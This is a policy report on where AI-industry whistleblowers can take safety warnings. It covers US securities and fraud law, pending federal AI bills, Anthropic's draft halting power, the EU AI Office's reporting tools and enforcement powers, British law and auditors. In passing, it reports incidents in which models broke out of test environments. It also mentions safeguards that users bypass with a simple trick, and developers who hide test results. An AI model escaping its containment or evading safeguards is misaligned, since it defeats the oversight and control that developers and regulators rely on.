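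Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases it with safeguards that staff expect users to get around easily, and publicly misrepresents the test results. They consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. The misrepresentation might interest the SEC if it influenced people who bought the company's shares. But any penalty would be for the misrepresentation, and the company could pay it, correct the record and go on selling the model. An employee with evidence that the model is unsafe would do well to send it to another body as well as the SEC.

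SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the SEC can punish a company for imposing such an agreement even if it never silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

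In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC asking it to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to a whistleblower award and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

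Rule 21F-17 is unusually easy for an AI worker to use. The complainants' main evidence was the wording of the contracts, so they didn't have to prove anything about a model. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so a company could comply by adding an exception for the SEC and still threaten a researcher who wanted to warn a biosecurity agency. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to write a similar ban into AI law. This would help workers who are still deciding whether to speak, because nondisclosure agreements can deter people even when no court would enforce them.

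### Fraud against the government

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for knowingly making a false claim for federal money. The whistleblower files her complaint under seal, meaning the court keeps it secret, and gives the Justice Department a copy and her evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and judges often extend this, sometimes for years. During that time, the department can compel documents, written answers and testimony.

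The department then decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can usually pursue it alone. A company that loses may have to pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government joined the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

Suppose a developer sells a model to a federal agency under a contract that requires it to disclose dangerous test results, and then hides some. An engineer who knows this may have a strong case if the hidden results would have mattered to the agency's decision to pay. If the developer sells the same model only to the public, she has no case under the Act. Whether she can use one of the government's strongest anti-fraud laws therefore depends on who the customers are, not on how dangerous the model is.

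The seal hides the suit from the employer at first, which gives the whistleblower some protection while she still works there. She must not reveal that the suit exists, and her lawyer will probably advise her not to discuss the facts publicly. Meanwhile, the model may stay on the market. Her name usually becomes public when the judge lifts the seal. This process is reasonable for reporting past fraud but poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next month.

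Gitau and colleagues point to a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general and the Justice Department. An employee of a developer with a federal contract may therefore already be protected when warning Congress of such a danger, even if no law has been broken. It is less clear whether the danger must be connected to the contract. The law exempts contracts with intelligence agencies.

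### Criminal tips

The Justice Department started its own pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers in August 2024. It can pay for original information that leads to the forfeiture of more than $1 million in criminal proceeds or other property. The programme's subjects at first included foreign bribery, domestic corruption and crimes involving banks. In May 2025 the department added others, such as fraud in federal procurement, customs fraud and sanctions violations. An award can reach 30 percent of the first $100 million in net proceeds. The department can always choose not to pay, whereas the SEC must pay anyone who meets its conditions.

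To qualify for a Justice Department award, an insider at an AI developer would need to know about something like a bribe to a foreign official or a lie told to win a federal contract. Recklessly releasing a model is not on the department's list of qualifying offences. She can also send prosecutors evidence of other crimes without expecting an award. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computer systems, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A tip about a customer who used a model for hacking would fit that priority. A developer whose agents broke out of a badly built test environment would be harder to prosecute, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent.

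The department promises to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential as far as the law allows, but it may need her as a witness, and defendants have rights to see evidence. Grand jury rules also restrict what prosecutors can tell her, so she may not know whether her report led to an investigation. Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues note that the maximum sentence is ten years, but that this law doesn't apply to most whistleblowing.

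### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a wider range of AI warnings, without requiring that the employer have a federal contract or have misled investors. It would cover dangers to which a company has failed to respond appropriately, violations of federal law related to AI, and security weaknesses that could let a foreign government or a thief steal a model. The worker would need a reasonable belief, but not proof. Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative fears would probably fall outside the bill, and reports to the press or watchdog groups certainly would.

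A worker who filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department would have to show only that her report contributed to her employer's decision. She could file up to six years after the retaliation, or sometimes later if she learned important facts afterwards. Her employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration or rely on a contract waiving her rights.

The bill would not give the department or any other body power to address the reported danger. Bullock and Arnold see it as an advantage that the bill would impose no new duties on companies except to refrain from retaliating. This probably makes the bill easier to pass, but it also means a company could ignore the warning and still comply fully with the law.

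Gitau and colleagues fear that an employer could exploit the requirement that the company has failed to respond appropriately, by pointing to any response, however cosmetic, and arguing that the worker was therefore not protected. They know of no precedent for the phrase in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. There is a case for the wording, since it encourages workers to let the company fix a problem first. But a researcher who has only a few days to decide whether to warn the government would have to do so before the courts had settled what the phrase means.

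Outside evaluators are a more obvious omission. A researcher at a testing organisation may learn that a developer has hidden results or designed a test to make a model look less capable, but the bill would probably not protect her because she does not work for the developer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary, and Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

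The bill also covers only violations of federal law. An engineer who reported that her employer had broken its published safety framework, in violation of SB 53, would depend on California law for protection. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws to the bill and state attorneys general to its list of recipients. Without these changes, a worker who reported through the New York Attorney General's portal might get no federal protection.

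Workers who face retaliation can also lose shares or a visa. Many AI workers hold much of their pay in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop an employer from taking those shares away. Double back pay could be small compared with the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The bill also does not mention immigration status, although a foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country.

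### Where the bill stood in late 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, according to the record of the US Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. In late September 2026, Grassley tried unsuccessfully to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting.

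In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed eight days earlier to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats blocked it over military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not over whistleblowers.

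The defence bill was still not final when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers' efforts to attach chip export rules to it. The whistleblower amendment can become law this year only if negotiators include it in the bill's final text. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Grassley would have to reintroduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

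The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Whistleblowers could then report breaches of these duties as violations of federal law.

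In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even if the state whistleblower laws survived, an ordinary Californian engineer might no longer have breaches of SB 53 to report. Equivalent federal duties would need to replace the state ones.

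### What Congress can do with a report

A worker can warn any member of Congress about a danger, even if it involves no violation of the law, but she may not be protected if her employer retaliates. The member can send the company questions, but only committees, which the majority party controls, can issue subpoenas. A committee can demand test results and internal messages, and call executives to testify publicly under oath.

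A company that refuses a subpoena can hold up an inquiry for months. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website. When he did not comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and in August a judge ordered him to produce the documents. The process took ten months, which is fast for a legal dispute but far too slow for a warning about a model due for release in a few weeks.

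Congress can order a halt only by passing a law, which the president can veto. But a hearing may lead a company to delay a release that would look reckless to the public, and it can give an agency grounds to act. A committee is therefore most useful when the danger will last for some time, or when a regulator has the power to intervene but hasn't done so.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made subpoenas more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Until this is settled, several committees may be interested in a whistleblower's report without any of them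 being clearly responsible for it.

House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and inform Congress. It could be a good first place to take a technical warning, but a caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas.

Private-sector workers generally have no legal right to have a congressional office keep their names secret, so a whistleblower should agree on confidentiality terms before handing anything over. The House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises members' staff on handling such reports but does not investigate them. Congress might also hear of dangers from the executive branch. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce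 Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

### Federal bodies that can test or stop a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, probably has more relevant technical expertise than the SEC or a congressional committee. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the Center's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as voluntary. The Center has no power to demand a model or block a release. If an employee reported a dangerous test result, the Center's staff might understand it at once but still need the company's permission to check it.

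It is doubtful that such a report would even be protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and the Center is arguably neither. The Great American AI Act would establish the Center in law, give it more than $300 million over three years, and put it in charge of overseeing developers' compliance. That would strengthen the case for treating it as a regulator.

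Trump's June executive order set up a separate review, in which developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The government has kept the framework for these reviews secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. An employee whose employer has not shown her the framework will find it hard to report a breach of it.

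The government can, however, force a developer to withdraw a model in some circumstances. In June 2026, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The shutdown lasted nineteen days. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department then withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

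This was real enforcement power, and an insider's report could prompt the government to use it again. But export law governs who may receive a technology, so it would be an awkward way to stop a dangerous experiment inside an American company's offices. Officials who use it that way will have to defend applying the law for a purpose Congress did not intend.

Several bills would create powers specifically for dangerous AI systems. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced the same month, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full case, and could skip advance notice to the company if the danger were too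 imminent to allow it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This could help the secretary act on an insider's warning that is credible but not yet proven.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to halt

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft federal bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. This is the leaked draft that Wiblin criticised. It would require developers to test their models, undergo outside evaluation, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft's halting power differs from the FRONTIER Act's mainly in who decides whether to use it.

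| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the secretary's request |
| Danger required | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, with renewal possible | 45 days, by Wiblin's account; renewal means proving the case again |

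Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days while completing the findings for a longer order. Anthropic's draft also has a 45-day limit, but the secretary would have to persuade a judge before that period began.

Wiblin also doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending", the wording in Anthropic's draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same words in its definition, so his objection applies to it too. Safety researchers can often describe a serious danger without knowing when it will happen, so either bill could leave the government arguing about the timing.

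Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace safety. The blogger replied that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that the government should be able to stop a frontier model first and argue afterwards.

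Anthropic had some reason to be wary, since the government had made it withdraw two models four months earlier. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He added that a weaker power might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Requiring a judge's approval guards against that abuse, but it is harder to justify making the government prove so much before it can get even a short order.

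The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The final wording would matter to a whistleblower because, if only the Commerce Department could seek a halt and it ignored her report, she would have no other office to ask for one.

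The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause covers state action to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin notes that the leaked text does not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so under the draft as written, states would keep the power to halt such a model. He suspects that the drafters meant to remove that power. He proposes letting state attorneys general petition the Washington court as well, which would give a whistleblower someone to turn to if the commerce secretary did nothing.

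In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Cimino said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Governor Newsom has proposed a broader power for California, which would let the state order the shutdown itself. Cimino also said the draft lets states keep their whistleblower laws.

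## The European AI Office and the national authorities

An insider in Europe can report concerns about a frontier model directly to the European AI Office, which supervises AI developers and enforces the rules on their models under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. After receiving a report, it can demand the developer's records and test the model, and the Commission can fine the company. The closest US equivalent is New York's Attorney General, but she has to take a developer to court.

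The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It sets heavier duties for developers of the most advanced ones, which it calls models with "systemic risk" because they could cause large-scale harm. Developers of frontier models will usually have these heavier duties.

### Reporting through the whistleblower tool

Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of certain AI systems, can use the tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission also includes former employees, according to *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025). *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025) adds suppliers, so someone at a firm that tests models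 under contract could probably use the tool too.

Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. According to the European Commission, they can use a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

Three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI had some input into the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

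The AI Office has also set itself deadlines for replying. If a researcher submits a report on Monday 1 February 2027, and each period is counted from that day, the Office should confirm receipt within seven working days (by 10 February) and tell her within fourteen working days (by 19 February) whether it is competent to handle the case. It should tell her about any follow-up within three months (by the start of May), or in exceptional cases within six (by August).

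These deadlines only require the Office to tell her something, so it could meet every one and still be investigating in August. They are also the same for urgent and routine warnings. Even so, she would know within three weeks whether to try somewhere else, whereas SB 53 doesn't require California's Attorney General to reply to her at all.

### The channels that require a name

The AI Office runs two other channels, and neither is anonymous. The European Commission says any person or organisation can use the Office's ordinary complaint tool, but must provide identification and contact details. The tool covers AI systems (products such as chatbots) that the Office supervises, but not complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties of providers of general-purpose models.

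Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain that the developer has breached those duties, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* explains. They must email a signed form that gives their reasons. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can get access to the file to defend itself. Because of this, a small company that depends on the developer's model might well decide not to complain.

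| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for companies using others' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to the developer or provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build on another developer's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems the Office supervises | AI systems the Office supervises | General-purpose models |
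| Name required | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these channels works well for an independent academic who finds that a released model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. She has no professional connection to the developer and no product built on its model, and the complaint tool does not cover the duty she would want to invoke. She can still write to the Office, but without the promise of a reply that comes with using the tool.

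### What the AI Office can demand or order

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act set out its main powers.

The Commission can start by requesting the safety documents that the AI Act obliges a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must answer each request by its deadline.

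The Office can also evaluate the model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An evaluation could help confirm a whistleblower's warning when the developer has never run the relevant test and so has no record of the result.

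After that, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that fails to carry it out. The listed measures do not expressly include halting a training run.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. To impose a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings, hear the developer's response and find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

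PPC Land reports that amendments in July 2026 added inspection powers and penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. These appear to concern AI systems that the Office supervises, not general-purpose models as such. If so, the Office has stronger tools for getting information about a developer's chatbot than about the underlying model, although catastrophic risks seem to call for the opposite.

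### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

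It is unclear how many developers received the safety questions. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects and would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the companies.

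The Office labelled these "simple" requests. For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be liable for a misleading answer. But Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests for information, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that the requests did not in themselves establish any violation. Published accounts up to early December describe no evaluation of a model under Article 92, no restriction and no fine. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, so the Office may not have been ready to carry out its own evaluations.

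These accounts also don't link any of the requests to a whistleblower. According to etailment, the requests followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, and those incidents were already public. The Office has shown that it will question powerful companies, but there is no public example yet of how it responds when the only evidence is an insider's report.

### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

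When the tool opened, European law did not specifically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, and the Office could offer them little more than confidentiality. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports under Article 87 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

Koivula and Koch, in a guide published by the Future of Life Institute, explain that if an employer demotes or dismisses a worker after she makes a report, the employer has to show that its decision had nothing to do with the report. She can win reinstatement and full back pay. She is protected even if an investigation later finds no breach, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and showed one. She may disclose trade secrets if that is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

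The Directive covers employees, former workers, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and individuals who help with a report. It does not protect organisations that help, so a worker who gets advice from a group like AIWI may have more protection than the group does.

A whistleblower can choose freely between her company's internal channel and a public authority. If the authority doesn't respond appropriately to her report within three months, or six in exceptional cases, she may be able to go to the press and keep her protection. That possibility also gives the authority a reason to meet its deadline. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public.

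The protection is less certain than this summary suggests, because the Directive works through each country's own law. Koivula and Koch note that all member states had passed laws by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission report found weaknesses in several of them, including in their protections against retaliation. Countries also differ on when a worker may go public. Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, although the Directive also covers reports to relevant EU bodies. A worker may therefore want to check her own country's law before relying on the Directive's protection.

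### An employee in San Francisco

A researcher in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But EU law will usually not protect her from retaliation, because that protection depends on her working relationship, not on where her employer sells its models. An American working under an EU employment contract could be covered. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* warns that the Office cannot protect workers in the United States.

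Californian law may not protect her either, because the AI Office is not among SB 53's protected recipients. It is also unclear whether the American immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to officials in Brussels. AIWI suggests that she may qualify for SEC protection if her information shows that the company materially misled shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

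She could send the same warning to California's Attorney General, and SB 53 might then protect her for that report. But if the company dismissed her, it might argue that it had done so for sending confidential files to Brussels. She would need legal advice before sending anything to either office.

Her main safeguard in Europe is anonymity, which the tool can only partly protect. The Commission must show a developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. If those findings depend on a memo that four people had seen, the company may guess who sent it.

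### When a national authority is competent

Many reports will concern a product that one company has built on another's model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure and some systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, supervise the other AI systems.

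Suppose an employee of a software company reports to the AI Office an illegal feature in the company's recruitment tool, which is built on another developer's model. The Office should tell her within fourteen working days that the case is outside its remit, and refer it to the appropriate national channel. It would need her consent to pass on anything that identified her. She might then have to wait through a second intake process, since the national authority does not have to follow the Office's timetable.

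National authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require it to correct a problem, and impose penalties. But it can be hard to find out which authority to approach. In April 2026, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* (European Commission) listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption. The entries for Germany, France and the Netherlands were blank, eight months after the deadline for naming an authority. Some countries have probably filled these gaps since. When enforcement began in August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) still stressed that member states needed to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources. National whistleblowing law may also send a worker to a different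 office first, such as Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, which passes reports on.

A report made to a national authority can also reach the AI Office. If the authority suspects a breach in a system that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. A worker who reports to the national authority first could therefore wait longer to learn whether an investigation will begin than someone who reports directly to the Office would normally wait for feedback.

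### Dangers that breach no duty

Releasing a model that gives effective help with biological weapons, as in the earlier example, would probably break the law in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, so failing to mitigate a grave one can itself be a breach. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer mostly has to follow the framework it wrote for itself.

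The AI Office is also concerned with a broader range of risks than SB 53 covers. The European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among them. These risks would probably include the earlier example of criminals using a model to shut down hospitals, even if a human directed the attack.

The Office can also investigate a danger when the developer has not breached any duty. Suppose a developer carries out every test the Act requires, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. An employee then discovers that a simple trick gets past the model's safeguards. The developer may have done nothing wrong so far, but Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk in the EU, and the second ground does not require a suspected breach.

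If the evaluation produces a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can request mitigation and, where necessary and appropriate, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that deliberately ignores such a request can be fined, even if the original release was lawful. On paper, a warning about a lawful but dangerous model can therefore go further than it probably would in California.

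Article 92 particularly mentions evaluations that follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The wording does not rule out an evaluation prompted by a whistleblower's report, but the Office would probably feel safer acting with the panel's support. It would then still need test results strong enough to substantiate the concern, and Article 92 sets no deadline for obtaining them.

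The employee's protection is narrower than the Office's power to investigate. Through its tool, the Office invites reports on activities that could endanger health or public trust even if they do not violate the Act, but the Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. An employee who reports only a danger may therefore be unprotected. If she has reasonable grounds to think the developer has failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk, she would be wise to explain them in her report.

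Dangers that arise before release are a bigger problem because the AI Act (text on ETO AGORA) does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Internal use can count in some circumstances. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, which does not extend to models with systemic risk. This supports the view that the Act covers a developer using such a model in its own operations, but Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection extends to risks that come solely from internal deployment.

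An employee who warns that a test environment is too weak to hold an unreleased model may therefore fall outside both the Act and the Directive. The Commission did question companies after models escaped from test environments, which suggests it takes a broad view of its authority. But a developer could contest that view in court, and an insider who relied on it would be taking a risk.

### The British contrast

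In Great Britain, by contrast, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But it is hard to find an official recipient with the authority to do anything about a frontier model.

The government's list of "prescribed persons" assigns each body a subject. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, for example, and the Health and Safety Executive covers certain dangers from work activities, including dangers to the public. A worker must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the recipient's subject and that her information is substantially true. As of 2025, no body on the list had frontier AI safety as its subject. Members of Parliament were on the list, but only for subjects that other bodies already covered.

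The AI Security Institute was not on the list of prescribed persons either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested models with their developers' cooperation, but it had no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop a release. A safety researcher in London who sent it a warning would have to meet the conditions for wider disclosures, which are stricter than those for disclosures to prescribed persons and allow a tribunal to consider whether it was reasonable to choose that recipient.

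The Health and Safety Executive may be the nearest match on the list. Its inspectors can prohibit work that creates a risk of serious injury, without first proving a breach. The law was written with factories and building sites in mind, so applying that power to an AI model would be new, and the Executive would need technical help to judge the danger. The London researcher could also report to the AI Office in Brussels if her employer sells its model in the EU. With an ordinary British contract, though, she would probably have no more protection under the Directive than her colleague in San Francisco.

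## Auditors and outside evaluators

An auditor can often see a company's records without a subpoena because the company has already given it access. That makes auditors a natural choice for employees who want to raise a warning, and they could also ease the shortage of technical experts in government. Accounting firms check companies' finances, public audit offices check government bodies, and organisations such as the nonprofit METR test AI models and review developers' safety practices. Of these, US accounting firms have the clearest legal duty to report what they find to a regulator.

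### How an accountant's finding reaches the SEC

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what an accounting firm must do if it learns of a possible illegal act while auditing a company that files accounts with the SEC. The firm has these duties however it learns of the act, including through a tip from an employee.

The firm first works out whether an illegal act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the firm must tell the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows, or the whole board if there is no committee. Many cases presumably end here because the company fixes the problem.

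The firm must also report directly to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that managers and directors have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that their failure would justify a non-standard audit opinion or the firm's resignation. If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the firm a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the firm must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns.

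No private party can sue the firm over the findings in that report, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send it. The duty also makes the report easier for the firm to justify to its client, since any other accounting firm would have had to send it too.

An AI safety warning would rarely reach the SEC through Section 10A, though. Suppose an engineer tells the accountants of a large listed developer that the company released a model in breach of its own safety framework. That would violate SB 53, so the accountants would have to tell managers and the audit committee. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Unless the accountants expected large lawsuits or lost sales, the effect on the accounts would not be material and they would not report it to the SEC. Section 10A would not apply to a dangerous release that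 broke no law.

Accountants have seldom taken the last step, reporting to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted only 29 Section 10A reports to the SEC between 1996 and May 2003. This could be because companies give in when an auditor threatens to report them, or because accountants avoid reaching conclusions that would oblige them to report. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the Enron and WorldCom frauds took place in those years.

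Audit committees also receive reports. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee must consist of independent directors, who hire the accounting firm, set its pay and oversee its work. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. This requirement doesn't cover a warning about biological weapons, though a company may choose to accept one. The arrangement prevents managers from controlling the auditor's pay or the handling of complaints, and a board could set up a similar one for safety.

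Accountants' staff also have some protection. Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors as well as the company's own. No equivalent rule covers AI evaluators, who do similar work.

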